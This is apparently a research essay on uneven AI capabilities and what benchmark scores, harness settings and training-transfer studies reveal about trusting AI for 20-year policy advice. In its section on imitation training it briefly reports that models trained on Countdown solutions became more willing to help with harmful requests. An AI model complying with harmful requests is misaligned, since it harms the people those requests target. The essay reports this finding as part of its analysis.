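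The scoring compares the number of actions that the AI system took on each level with a human baseline, which is roughly the median among people who finished that level:

level score = (human actions / AI actions)²

A system that needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25% for the level, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more, and unfinished levels count as zero. A system can therefore score low despite having some real ability. One that finished every level of every game but always took five times as many actions as the baseline would score only 4%.

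When ARC-AGI-3 was released in March 2026, the best score by a leading model was 0.50%, from Claude Opus 4.6. Scores were this low because the models mostly failed to make progress, not because they played inefficiently. OpenAI writes that its GPT-5.5, which scored 0.4%, could barely play the games. In July GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%, although OpenAI credits the same model with solving the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing open problem in mathematics. This is a clear case of jaggedness, because a mathematician who could do that but could not work out a simple puzzle game would be very unusual.

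### Model or harness

Some of the unevenness came from how the foundation ran the test. A model plays through a harness, software that shows it each screen, passes on its moves and controls what it can remember. OpenAI found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest moves when the record grew long. GPT-5.6 Sol therefore had to work out the game again on every turn. OpenAI changed two settings so that the model kept its reasoning and summarized long records instead of dropping the oldest moves. On the public games, which are easier than the official ones, its score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

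OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but the foundation's own tests in September support the point. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results for a newer OpenAI model on both the standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, and one that uses the developer's own memory features:

| Model and set of games | Standard harness | Developer's memory features |
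|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, official set (March 2026) | 0.50% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, official set (July 2026) | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, public set (July 2026) | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra, official set (September 2026) | 62.7% | 99.9% |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that news reports often compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which confuses a better harness with a better model. The fair comparison is between Sol's 7.8% and Astra's 62.7%. Using the developer's memory features, with reasoning effort set to "none", Astra still scored 96.7%, well above its best result on the standard harness.

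The officials considering the nuclear programme should therefore ask which system produced the record they are relying on. A forecasting company's system may combine a model with news searches, repeated forecasts and a method for averaging them. If the officials put their question about reactors to the same model in an ordinary chat window, they are using a different system, whose record may be much worse or unknown.

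It is also unclear which ability the models lacked in March. The foundation argues that they could see the games well enough. In a variant of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% by itself and 97.1% with a harness that Duke University researchers had built, which would be impossible if it could not read the screen. On another game it scored 0% with or without the harness. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition*, a preprint from November 2026, takes the opposite position, stating in its subtitle that "perception, not planning" governs performance on the benchmark. The disagreement matters because planning is much closer to strategy than reading a grid is. If perception was the main obstacle, the low scores were weak evidence about the models' ability to plan.

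### How much the quick recovery proves

The best score on the standard harness rose from 0.50% to 62.7% in less than six months. With its developer's memory features and its highest reasoning setting, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize found that the leading models tend either to miss how a game works or to play it about as efficiently as people do. It had expected AI systems to keep needing more exploration than people, even on games they could solve.

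People who expect competence to become general can fairly point to this. A gap that looked fundamental in March had mostly closed by September, so what AI can't do now is a poor guide to what it will be unable to do next year. The fact that older models were bad at puzzle games doesn't mean current ones must be bad at strategy.

But anyone could see the scores in the games. OpenAI noticed the low results, read through the records of play, and within months of the release found settings that raised the scores. Nobody can do this for a weakness in advice about the 2040s, because 20-year policies have no score that would show it.

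The recovery may also be narrower than it looks. The ARC Prize Foundation believes that training on large numbers of similar puzzles, deliberate or not, inflated scores on its two earlier benchmarks. As evidence, it cites a Gemini model that used the benchmark's colour code in its reasoning although the prompt had not mentioned it. The official games of ARC-AGI-3 are private and differ from the public ones, which makes scores harder to inflate this way, but not impossible. The foundation regards Astra's result as meaningful progress in generalization, but it also says that the games have fixed rules and definite goals and do not represent the open-endedness of the real world. A 20-year energy policy, for example, has neither fixed rules nor an agreed goal.

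The ARC Prize Foundation considers "jagged intelligence" an imprecise description. It believes models do well where they both know enough about a subject and have been trained on tasks whose answers can be checked exactly, and that this explains the unevenness. If this is right, the gaps are more predictable than the word "jagged" suggests, and long-range strategy is one area where we should expect them.

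### One factor among models, a different profile from people

The general factor in benchmark scores may seem to conflict with all this, but both can be true. Suppose three models take a test of abstract puzzles and a test of graduate-level science, and a person with no scientific training takes both as well (the numbers are invented):

| Test-taker | Puzzles | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 10 | 70 |
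| Model B | 20 | 80 |
| Model C | 30 | 90 |
| Person | 95 | 25 |

Among the models, the two tests correlate perfectly, and a single factor explains all the variation in their scores. But every model is far better at science than at puzzles, while the person is far better at puzzles. Adding this one person to the sample changes the correlation from 1 to about −0.88. An analysis of models alone can't reveal the imbalance they share, because standardizing the scores removes it.

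Real data show a milder version of the same pattern. The Epoch Capabilities Index gives each model a single score. A four-axis extension of it, which appeared in late summer 2026, also includes human test-takers at nine levels, from an average person to a committee of experts. On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, skilled people without the relevant training score 22%, slightly worse than guessing. Experts in the subject score about 81%, and the best model about 95%. But most people find abstract visual puzzles easy and many models have found them hard, so no single scale can fit both sets of results.

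The four axes are named after the benchmarks that depend on them most. They are fluid intelligence (mainly abstract puzzles), scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities (long tasks such as fixing software) and performance on older question-answering tests. The leading models were probably above every human level on the scientific axis, at about the level of a skilled generalist on the agentic axis, and probably above the average person but below experts on fluid intelligence. The older tests are less informative because nobody had run most of them on recent models.

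These placements are fragile. The index has scores for only 6% of the possible combinations of test-taker and benchmark, and the average test-taker has about six scores. Without extra assumptions, repeated runs of the analysis found different sets of axes. One of these assumptions is that an expert is at least as good as a generalist on every skill. Even with the assumptions, four of the ten runs placed the human levels differently, and in those runs the best models were still below the average person on fluid intelligence. The index also predates Astra. The conclusion that models and people have different profiles is much safer than any particular ranking because it is visible in the raw scores.

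This difference can mislead anyone choosing an adviser. Officials who have worked with many human experts have learned, usually without thinking about it, which abilities go together in people. Someone who can explain reactor physics in detail, build a financial model overnight and forecast gas prices accurately has probably also learned to notice when a plan is politically hopeless. These abilities go together because of how people learn and the careers that lead them to become advisers. An AI system can have the first three without the fourth, even if abilities are highly correlated across models.

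### Gans's model: good averages and local failures

In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, explains mathematically how a system can be good on average and still be risky to rely on. He treats jaggedness as a problem of information, in which the user may know the system's average quality but not its reliability on the question at hand.

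His main illustration is a bridge. The supports are questions the system can answer correctly, and the planks between them are answers it fills in from its nearest knowledge. Suppose spans of 2 metres and 8 metres alternate, so the average span is 5 metres. Someone crossing the bridge walks 80% of the distance on the long spans, so the average weighted by distance is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. Statisticians call this difference the inspection paradox. If spans of up to 6 metres are safe enough, the 5-metre average makes the bridge look safe even though 80% of the walk is on spans that are too long.

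In the full model, questions lie along a line and the correct answer wanders randomly from one question to the next. The system has the right answers at scattered points and estimates the rest by drawing straight lines between them. For a question between two such points, the expected squared error is

error = (distance to the left point × distance to the right point) / length of the gap

The error is zero at either end of the gap and largest in the middle, and averages one-sixth of the gap's length. The user gains 1 − error/*q* from relying on the system and nothing from doing without it, where *q* is high if mistakes do little harm or are easy to catch.

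A tolerance of 6 metres corresponds to *q* = 1. The average gain from relying on the system is then 1 − 2/6 = 0.67 on the short spans and 1 − 8/6 = −0.33 on the long ones. A user who relies on it everywhere averages 0.2 × 0.67 + 0.8 × (−0.33) = −0.13, and would be better off without it. A user who can tell the spans apart and relies on the system only on the short ones gains an average of 0.2 × 0.67 = 0.13.

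Gans also models improvement by doubling the number of supports. The spans shrink to 1 and 4 metres, but the user still spends 80% of the distance on the longer ones. He concludes that improvement raises reliability without making it more even. This is correct, but a user who can tolerate spans of up to 6 metres may not care, because every span is now shorter than that. In the full model, where the gaps are random, some dangerous ones always remain, but they become rare as the system improves. With an average gap of 5 metres, about 66% of questions fall in gaps longer than 6 metres. Doubling the density of known answers reduces this to 31%, and doubling it again reduces it to 5%. The model is therefore consistent with both sides of the argument over ARC-AGI-3.

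The inspection paradox arises if the evaluator gives each gap equal weight, however many questions fall inside it. A benchmark that sampled questions in the same proportions as users ask them would get the average right, though users still wouldn't know which answers to trust. Real benchmarks probably err in the direction Gans describes, since their designers need questions with known answers, but his paper is theoretical and does not measure the size of the error.

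Long-range strategy is a bad case in this model because few 20-year policies have known results, and those that do come from different circumstances, so the supports are far apart. Gans also assumes that users can gradually learn where a system is reliable by relying on it and seeing what happens, and shows that this can be slow when there are many kinds of question. Officials can hardly learn this way if they have to wait 20 years for each result.

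### A controlled study of where unevenness comes from

Gans takes the gaps as given. In *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?*, Tsiokos (2026) tries to find out how they arise, using neural networks small enough to check completely.

In each round of the task, the network reads four records, each of which adds weight to one of five slots. The lower layer of the task is to add up the weight in each slot. The upper layer is to predict what kind of board will come next, and it depends only on the total in slot 1. A high total switches a hidden mode on, a low total switches it off, and a total in between leaves it unchanged. The mode determines the probabilities for the next board. To predict well, a network has to judge slot 1 correctly and remember the mode, but it can ignore the other four slots.

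Tsiokos trained networks only on the prediction, and they learned little of the lower layer beyond what they needed for it. He tested this with a probe, a simple classifier used to read a quantity from a network's internal state. The probe recovered the total in slot 1, which the prediction required, for 97 to 98% of boards, but the totals in the other slots for only 5 to 10%.

The networks' predictions were excellent on average, with an error less than a thirtieth of the pass mark. But on sequences that Tsiokos constructed to be difficult, the worst errors were about as large as the whole difference between the two modes, as if the network had the mode exactly wrong. The boards that the networks misjudged usually had a slot 1 total close to a cutoff.

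Supplying the missing knowledge helped, but not always. Some networks had learned the totals from direct training but did not use them in their predictions. Connecting the totals to the predictions reduced the number of misjudged boards by a factor of 1.3 to 17. When Tsiokos supplied the exact totals with a separate input for each possible total, networks misjudged at most 2 of the 24,435 possible boards, but when he supplied them as plain numbers, networks misjudged between 10 and 317. A system can therefore contain the right information and still fail to use it, which would make it hard to infer good judgment from a demonstration of knowledge.

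These networks are tiny, most of the comparisons rest on three training runs each, and Tsiokos has not yet tested larger systems. If the result carries over to them, a system trained to forecast next month's events might learn only as much about how governments and markets work as those forecasts require. Its accurate record would reflect real skill, but it could still know little about slow processes that rarely affect outcomes within months. The gradual loss of public support for nuclear power is one such process, and it could decide the result of a 20-year programme.

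## Does training on checkable tasks improve other skills?

The officials planning a nuclear programme need to know why scores on different benchmarks rise together, which the correlations alone don't explain. If training a model on mathematics and short-range forecasts also improves its strategic judgment, its record on those tasks is evidence about its advice. If developers have to improve each skill separately, the officials may learn very little from that record. Epoch AI calls the first explanation "deep" and the second "contingent".

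In the deep explanation, a single ability determines how well a model does on tasks that look unrelated. Developers can only raise that ability, which makes the model better at everything. In the contingent explanation, models have many separate abilities, and each takes its own work to improve. Customers want models that can do many things, so developers work on all of these abilities at once, and the scores rise together.

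Suppose a developer releases three models, each with a larger budget than the last, and trains them all for mathematics and coding but not for strategy (the scores are invented):

| Model | Mathematics | Coding | Strategy, if "deep" is right | Strategy, if "contingent" is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 40 | 35 | 20 | 20 |
| Second | 60 | 55 | 40 | 20 |
| Third | 80 | 75 | 60 | 20 |

The mathematics and coding columns are the same under both explanations, so a factor analysis of the benchmarks would find one general factor either way. The explanations differ only about strategy, the untrained skill, and nobody has real scores to fill in those columns.

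AI history has examples of both. AlphaGo played Go better than any person but could do nothing else. Early language models, trained only to predict the next word of ordinary web text, overtook specialized systems on many language tasks. Epoch AI considers the Claude models' distinctive profile slight evidence for the contingent explanation, since Anthropic's focus on coding agents did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

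Experiments can give better evidence about transfer than correlations can. Researchers train one model on a single kind of task and measure how its other scores change. Any change must come from the training, because nothing else about the model is different.

### Training with checked answers

Much of the recent progress in AI reasoning has come from reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. The model attempts each question several times, the program marks every attempt, and the training algorithm makes the successful ones more likely. A widely used algorithm, GRPO, compares each attempt with the others on the same question:

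advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

If a model gets two out of eight attempts at a question right, and a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each attempt's advantage is its reward minus the average, divided by the standard deviation, which is about 1.73 for the correct attempts and −0.58 for the wrong ones. The algorithm then makes the text in the correct attempts more likely and the text in the wrong ones less likely. If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

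*Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (Cheng, Hao and colleagues, 2025) used three kinds of automatic check. For mathematics and logic, a rule compares the model's final answer with a stored one. For code, the computer runs the model's program on test cases. For science questions, whose answers can be worded in many ways, a second model checks whether the response agrees with a reference answer. Cheng and colleagues regard the shortage of reliable rewards as a main obstacle to using reinforcement learning outside mathematics and code.

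The shortage is far worse for long-range strategy. A 20-year energy policy has no stored answer, and waiting for its results would be too slow. In the main experiments by Cheng and colleagues, a single training step used 8,192 marked answers, from 16 attempts at each of 512 questions. Past policies could supply some rewards, but there are few of them, the model's training data probably includes how they turned out, and results are known only for the options that governments chose.

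Partial credit can help when a task is too hard for the model to complete. In *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents*, Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) trained a model on office tasks that typically required using software tools 30 to 40 times. Given four attempts at each task, the model fully completed only 16.8% of the tasks at least once. When they gave credit for each requirement met, plus a little for effort, 82.7% of the tasks produced some reward. A similar checklist for an energy plan could reward the model for discussing fuel prices and accident risk, but not for judging them correctly.

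Developers can also train a reward model to predict which responses people prefer, and use its scores as the reward. This works for any question, including strategic ones. But it trains the adviser to give advice that people like, and in the BCG experiment, graders found advice from consultants who had GPT-4 more persuasive even when it was wrong.

### Mathematics training and tests in other fields

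Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained the same base model, Qwen3-14B, in two ways using only mathematics. One version learned by reinforcement learning, with a reward for correct final answers. The other learned by imitation, also called supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a model learns to reproduce worked solutions. The solutions came from a larger model, and Huan and colleagues kept only those that reached the right answer. These are some of the scores, in per cent:

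| Test | Before training | Reinforcement learning | Imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 13.0 | 55.7 | 52.0 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 42.6 | 57.7 | 55.9 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7 | 40.6 | 21.9 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 10.7 | 65.4 | 68.6 |
| Medical questions (HeadQA) | 37.6 | 40.2 | 34.8 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2 | 70.0 | 42.3 |
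| Recognizing made-up claims (HaluEval) | 35.7 | 40.7 | 2.3 |

Both versions improved greatly at mathematics. On the table's six non-mathematical tests, the reinforcement-learning version improved on all six, while the imitation version got worse on four. Huan and colleagues also examined more than 20 public models that were good at mathematics. Most failed to carry their gains into other fields, but those trained by reinforcement learning succeeded more often than those trained by imitation.

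Their explanation is that reinforcement learning changes a model less than imitation training does. When they asked for a resignation email, the imitation-trained model's reply differed at 158 points from what the original model would most likely have written, compared with 14 for the model trained with reinforcement learning. The imitation-trained model often added words typical of mathematical reasoning, such as "Wait" and "Hmm".

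Some of these gains may not come from transferred reasoning skill. The change in the instruction-following score from 69.2 to 70.0 shows only that training did not harm this skill. On the four tests of reasoning outside mathematics, about 87% of the reinforcement-learning version's total relative gain came from the planning test. Both versions improved by almost the same amount on that test from a very low start, so the original model may have scored poorly only because its answers were not in the required format.

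In a broader comparison, Cheng and colleagues trained models on 3,000 examples from one of six fields and tested them on all six. The models got better at mathematics, coding and science after training in other fields. They improved much less at solving logic puzzles, predicting a program's output and answering questions about tables, and needed direct training on these. Within mathematics and coding, training in other fields helped most on the easier tests, and it barely helped on the hardest tasks in the study. *Transferability for General Reasoning* (2026) also reports that transfer varies sharply with the field used for training.

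The most extreme result came from zebra puzzles, in which the solver works out from clues who lives in which house. Three publicly available models of the same size, trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics or mainly on science and technology, scored 1% or less. Cheng and colleagues' model, trained on all six fields, including these puzzles, scored 39.4%.

Cheng and colleagues suggest that mathematics, coding and science transfer well because the base model's training data covers them heavily, and further training in any field brings out what the model learned from that data. They cite studies in which Qwen models improved at mathematics even when the rewards were random or wrong. The models can hardly have learned mathematics from random rewards, so they must already have had the ability. The same effect could help with strategy, since the training data also includes a lot of history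 and policy analysis. But further training can bring out good strategic judgment only if the model acquired some from that data.

### Whether imitation carries over too

Strategy has few automatic rewards, but experts can already write examples of good strategic reasoning. If skills learned by imitation transferred well, developers could train models on these examples instead. The results from Huan and colleagues were discouraging, but two later studies contradict them.

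Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, first reproduced the weak transfer by training a model on 20,480 mathematics solutions in a single pass. When they trained it on the same solutions for eight passes, scores in other fields often fell at first, then recovered and passed their starting point. Science rose from 44.1% to 63.3%, programming from 37.5% to 55.1%, and following instructions from 64.2% to 68.9%. Huan and colleagues may therefore have tested a model that had not finished learning.

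Ren and colleagues also trained the model on worked solutions to Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target. Its science score rose from 44.1% to 53.0% and its programming score from 37.5% to 43.8%. The game is unrelated to both subjects, so the model probably learned general habits such as checking its work and backtracking when an approach fails. Weaker models given similar examples mostly learned to write longer answers. The trained models also became more willing to help with harmful requests.

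Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, argue that earlier comparisons gave imitation too little data. Reinforcement learning typically uses eight attempts at each question, while imitation uses one solution. When they gave both methods the same number of attempts, about 138,000, imitation did as well as reinforcement learning on tests outside mathematics, and with a mixture of sources it did better. They traced part of the gain to rare solution methods, which only the larger datasets included often enough for a model to learn. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) had already reported that imitation could match reinforcement learning with suitable data.

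In this study, several imitation-trained models scored around 1% on MMLU-Pro, far below what guessing would give on a test where most questions have ten options. They probably failed to present their answers properly, so it is hard to tell from these scores how well they reasoned.

Neither study offers an easy way around the missing rewards, because both relied on checked answers to build their examples. Ren and colleagues used only solutions with correct results, and when they trained the same model on lower-quality mathematics solutions, its programming score fell from 37.5% to 20.4%. In the best mixture used by Hou and colleagues, 90% of the examples came from a model that had already been through reinforcement learning. Nobody can filter examples of strategic reasoning by checking the answers. Experts could choose the examples they find convincing, but a model might then learn only to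 sound like those examples. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes a study in which training on just ten examples with corrupted content substantially improved reasoning scores, which suggests that models sometimes learn mainly the format.

### From checked answers to open-ended questions

All the tests so far had answers that a program could mark. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, came closer to the officials' problem by testing whether training on checkable questions also improves answers to open-ended ones. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on 5,000 mathematics problems with checked answers. They trained another copy on 5,000 conversational requests, using a reward model. A larger model then judged how often each one's open-ended responses were better than a reference model's:

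| Training | Mathematics (MATH500) | Coding (HumanEval) | Open-ended (AlpacaEval 2) | Open-ended (Arena-Hard) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics, checked answers | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Conversation, reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

Mathematics training produced 45% of the gain from conversational training on one open-ended test and 71% on the other. This transfer was substantial but soon reached a limit. The model trained on 5,000 mathematics problems did about as well on the open-ended tests as a model that other researchers had trained on 46 times as many checkable questions from many fields. Skills also transferred in the other direction, with conversational training improving mathematics and coding nearly as much as mathematics training did.

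Better formatting explains little of the improvement in mathematics. Yin and colleagues found that formatting errors affected only 1.8% of answers to begin with, while reasoning errors fell from 26.6% to about 20%.

The open-ended tests measure which response a judge prefers, not whether the advice works. This limitation matters more for a recommendation on reactors than for drafting a letter.

### Training agents

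Strategy also involves acting over many steps, so experiments with agents (models that carry out tasks by using software or moving through a simulated world) are relevant. Their results are mixed.

In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) used four environments: an online shop, a simulated household, a simulated laboratory, and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes to a target. In early experiments, models got worse in unfamiliar environments as they improved in the one they were training in. An environment's realism did not predict how well training in it carried over to others. Training in Sokoban prepared models for the laboratory tasks better than training in the household did, although the household and laboratory tasks look much more alike.

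Liu and colleagues attribute this to how much information the model must process at each step and how much planning the task requires. Four environments are too few to establish such a pattern, but Liu and colleagues also tested the effect of the amount of information directly. They added irrelevant details to what the model saw during training, and this consistently improved its performance elsewhere. Developers who build a realistic simulation of energy policy therefore can't assume that training in it will carry over to real policy better than training on an abstract puzzle.

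Mehta and colleagues got a more encouraging result after training a model on 363 tasks involving spreadsheets, calendars, web browsing and similar office work, but no software engineering. The model's score rose from 20.5% to 26.3% on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of fixing problems in real software, and from 44.9% to 47.7% on Terminal-Bench 2, a test of difficult command-line work. It also ran a formal test of its changes in 73.3% of the SWE-Bench Pro tasks, up from 37.5%, and repeated its own investigations less often. Habits like these could be useful in almost any long task, including strategic planning.

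The evidence comes from one training run, and Mehta and colleagues don't claim that the results are statistically significant. They work for Surge AI, which sells training data and so benefits if such training improves many other skills. Before the reinforcement learning, the model was trained to imitate 3,000 office-task attempts by another model, Kimi K2.6, and some of the useful habits may have come from that earlier training.

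### Learning to forecast share prices

Another experiment tested training on forecasting itself. In *Can Language Models Learn to Forecast Stock Prices?*, Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026) built an environment in which a model can look up share prices, market indicators and news from before a given date, then predicts how much a company's share price will change over a period of 1 to 126 trading days (up to about six months). A prediction in the wrong direction scores 0, and one in the right direction scores higher the closer it is to the actual change. For example, a forecast of +3% when the price rises by 5% scores about 75 out of 100.

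Training raised a 30-billion-parameter model's score from 27.4 to 54.7 on 396 test cases with decision dates from May 2025 to June 2026. The model was trained first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning, on 3,807 cases from 2011 to 2023. After training, it scored higher than GPT-5.6, Claude Fable 5 and GLM-5.3, a leading general-purpose model that had no training in this environment. A simple momentum rule, which bets that recent price trends will continue, scored 42.0.

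| Test cases | Trained 30B model | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|
| All 396 cases | 54.7 | 52.4 |
| Short horizons (1–10 trading days) | 56.4 | 48.9 |
| Long horizons (21–126 trading days) | 52.3 | 57.4 |
| March–June 2026, selected cases | 54.2 | 28.1 |
| March–June 2026, all candidate cases | 35.2 | 19.3 |

The two models swap places at long horizons, but this doesn't show that training on checkable forecasts helps only with the near future, because nearly half of the training cases (1,832 of 3,807) had long horizons. The study also doesn't report how the 30B model did at each horizon before training, so the model may have improved as much at long horizons as at short ones. Testing for transfer would require training a model only on short horizons and then testing it on long ones.

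GLM-5.3's lead at long horizons is also uncertain. It rests on 164 cases, each scored anywhere from 0 to 100, and the study gives no margin of error for it. The lead may also reflect leaked answers, because GLM-5.3 came out in August 2026, after all the decision dates, and its training data may have included some of the later prices or news. Judging from the reported scores, it averaged about 64 in the first two test periods, then fell to 28.1 in the last. The momentum rule stayed near 42 throughout, so the cases had not obviously become harder. The 30B model was built on one released before the test period began, and its score hardly changed.

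Much of the trained model's gain may also be specific to the scoring method. About 79% of it came from better predictions of the size of price changes, and the scoring method favors bold predictions. Suppose a forecaster thinks a share has a 55% chance of rising by 5% and a 45% chance of falling by 5%. Predicting the average expected change of +0.5% would give an expected score of only 10, while predicting +5% would give 55. A model can therefore improve its score by learning to state larger numbers, without better information about companies, which a proper scoring rule would not allow. Larger numbers do not explain the whole improvement, however. When Guo and colleagues enlarged a smaller untrained model's forecasts by the best factor for each horizon, its score rose from 24.0 to 34.2, while training raised it to 47.0.

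The test cases were also easier than real forecasting. Guo and colleagues kept only cases where the evidence available at the time pointed towards what later happened, so they had to know the outcome to choose them. Only 130 of the 412 candidates from the last period met this condition. On all 412, the trained 30B model still scored highest, but its score fell to 35.2, against 28.3 for the momentum rule.

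For the officials, the study is good evidence that training can improve a specific kind of forecast whose outcome is known within months. It also shows that the best forecaster over two weeks may not be the best over six months, but it provides almost no evidence about forecasts over decades.

### The best case for each explanation

The experiments support the deep explanation more than one might expect. Training on a number game improved science scores, training on office work improved software repair, and training on mathematics problems improved replies to open-ended requests. Most of the models were small. Ren and colleagues found that stronger models transferred more than weaker ones, so the much larger models that the officials would consult may transfer more still. The models seem to carry over working habits that would all help with a 20-year plan, such as checking results, abandoning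 bad approaches and keeping the original goal in view.

Supporters of the contingent explanation can point to the logic puzzles that needed their own training, the agents that got worse in unfamiliar environments, and the limited benefit of checked answers for open-ended requests. Epoch AI sees stronger evidence in developers' spending. Developers invest heavily in specialized data, including training environments for particular industries, which they would need less if training on a few subjects improved everything. Epoch AI acknowledges that developers might still buy such data even if transfer were excellent, since direct training would probably help somewhat more.

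Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, said in a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that models generalize dramatically worse than people. He compared them to a student who becomes excellent at competitive programming after 10,000 hours of practice, but is likely to have a worse career than a student who does well after only 100. This is an experienced researcher's impression, not a measurement, and newer models have appeared since. If he is right, the problem matters more for strategy than for mathematics. Statesmen have to learn from a handful of wars, treaties and energy crises, and a system that needs thousands of marked examples can't learn the same lessons from so few.

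Even if the contingent explanation is right, Epoch AI expects models to keep improving on many tasks as long as developers can pay for suitable data and computing power, although they would have to pay for each improvement separately. Strategic judgment would then fall behind, because no developer can buy a large set of reliably graded decisions that play out over 20 years.

### A test with an unusual benchmark

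Epoch AI suggests a test that could distinguish between the two explanations. Researchers would give many models an unusual, uncontaminated benchmark and compare the results with the models' general capability scores. If the deep explanation is right, the generally stronger models should do better on this benchmark too, even though nobody has trained them for it. If the contingent explanation is right, their advantage should be small or absent.

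Epoch AI sees two difficulties. One is that developers keep their training data secret, so a test that seems unusual to its designers may resemble thousands of exercises a developer has bought, and a high correlation would then prove little.

The other difficulty is that benchmarks tend to attract attention when the best models do badly on them. If 20 teams each invent an odd test, and people hear mainly about the two that the leading models fail, competence will look more uneven than it is. The teams could reduce this bias by announcing their tests in advance and publishing every result. To be useful to the officials, some of the tests would also have to resemble strategy, with incomplete information, competitors who react, and decisions whose effects build up.

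## Predicting which new ventures raise money: a live tournament

In the autumn of 2025, three strategy researchers ran a test with some of these features. They asked 19 language models and several hundred people to predict which of 30 new technology ventures would raise the most money on Kickstarter, a website where inventors ask the public to fund products in advance. Investors and companies make similar predictions when they choose which proposals to examine closely. The forecasters had incomplete information, and no developer could have trained a model on these ventures. But rivals did not react to the predictions, and no decision led to another.

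### How the tournament worked

The researchers chose American projects with funding goals of at least $10,000 that had launched after the newest model's training data ended. The projects included a modular vacuum cleaner, a ring for controlling a computer and an app for finding basketball games. GPT-5 condensed each project's page into about 500 words on the product, the team and the risks, leaving out names and the amount pledged so far.

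All the predictions date from 31 October to 2 November 2025, while the campaigns were running, and the researchers posted them publicly before the results came in. No model could have learned the final totals in training or looked them up, but some information about the results may still have leaked indirectly. GPT-5's input probably included the amounts already pledged when it wrote the summaries. It may have described popular projects more favourably even without mentioning the sums, which would have helped people as well as models.

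Each model compared the 30 projects two at a time. It judged each of the 435 possible pairs twice, once in each order, for a total of 870 comparisons. Each time, it wrote about 300 words of analysis and then named the project it predicted would raise more money. A project's rank depended on how many of its 58 comparisons it won. Using both orders guards against a bias towards whichever project comes first. A model that always chose the first project would give every project 29 wins, so they would all tie.

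The researchers also recruited 346 employed Americans with managerial experience. Each compared three pairs of ventures. This gave about 1,040 choices for 870 comparisons, so a single manager decided most of them. The researchers then pooled the choices into one ranking.

Finally, three investors ranked all 30 projects from printed summaries, on camera so that they could not use AI. They were students or recent graduates of a leading American MBA programme, with experience in fields such as venture capital and consulting. They sorted the summaries directly, which took less work than making 870 written comparisons.

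### Models against people

The main measure was the rank correlation between each predicted ranking and the money that the projects finally raised:

| Forecaster | Rank correlation | Pairs in the right order | Share of top-five money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (best model) | 0.74 | 79% | over 83% |
| Best investor | 0.45 | 67% | 50% |
| Managers, pooled | 0.19 | 56% | 85% |
| Weakest investor | 0.04 | 52% | under 50% |
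| Random ranking | 0 | 50% | 19% |

The working paper's discussion gives 60% instead of 67% for the best investor's pairs, but 67% is probably right because a correlation of 0.45 normally corresponds to about 65%.

The 19 models averaged 0.51, slightly above the best investor. With only 30 projects, a random ranking would score above about 0.31 one time in 20, so the scores of the pooled managers and the weakest investor could be due to chance. The gap between Gemini 2.5 Pro and the best investor is fairly convincing but not conclusive (p = 0.063). Luck is also more likely to have raised the top score among 19 models than the top score among three investors.

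The researchers repeated the exercise with 26 newer projects, this time testing only AI models. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell to 0.63, and GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting scored 0.69. The models did well both times, but they were compared with people on only one set of 30 projects. All these models are now at least a year old.

Combining the best investor's ranking with Gemini's gave a correlation of 0.67, lower than Gemini's ranking alone. The researchers warn of an "augmentation trap", in which human review makes good machine predictions worse. This matters for proposals that leave the final decision to people, although officials who question an adviser and then decide for themselves are not averaging two lists. *Can AI Do Strategy?*, the introduction to a March 2026 special issue of *Strategy Science*, describes an experiment closer to their situation. People with access to a language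 model considered more aspects of a strategic problem, but in less depth, and their foresight did not improve.

### Rank correlation and money

The managers' pooled ranking looks poor by rank correlation but excellent by the measure in the table's last column. That measure is the money raised by the five projects a forecaster ranked highest, divided by the money raised by the actual top five.

The two measures give different results because the amounts raised were extremely uneven. The computer ring raised $481,926 and the vacuum cleaner $428,684, together 78% of the top-five total, while six projects raised less than $100 each. Ranking a $10 app and a $14 app in the wrong order lowers the rank correlation as much as ranking the ring and the vacuum cleaner in the wrong order. The money measure depends almost entirely on the two big winners.

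Ranking both winners in the top five would capture at least 78% of the money, and ranking only one there would capture at most 66%. The best investor, at 50%, must have missed one of them, and the managers almost certainly had both. The difference between 85% and 50% comes largely from where a single project was ranked, but a random top five would include both winners only about 2% of the time, so the managers' result was probably not just luck.

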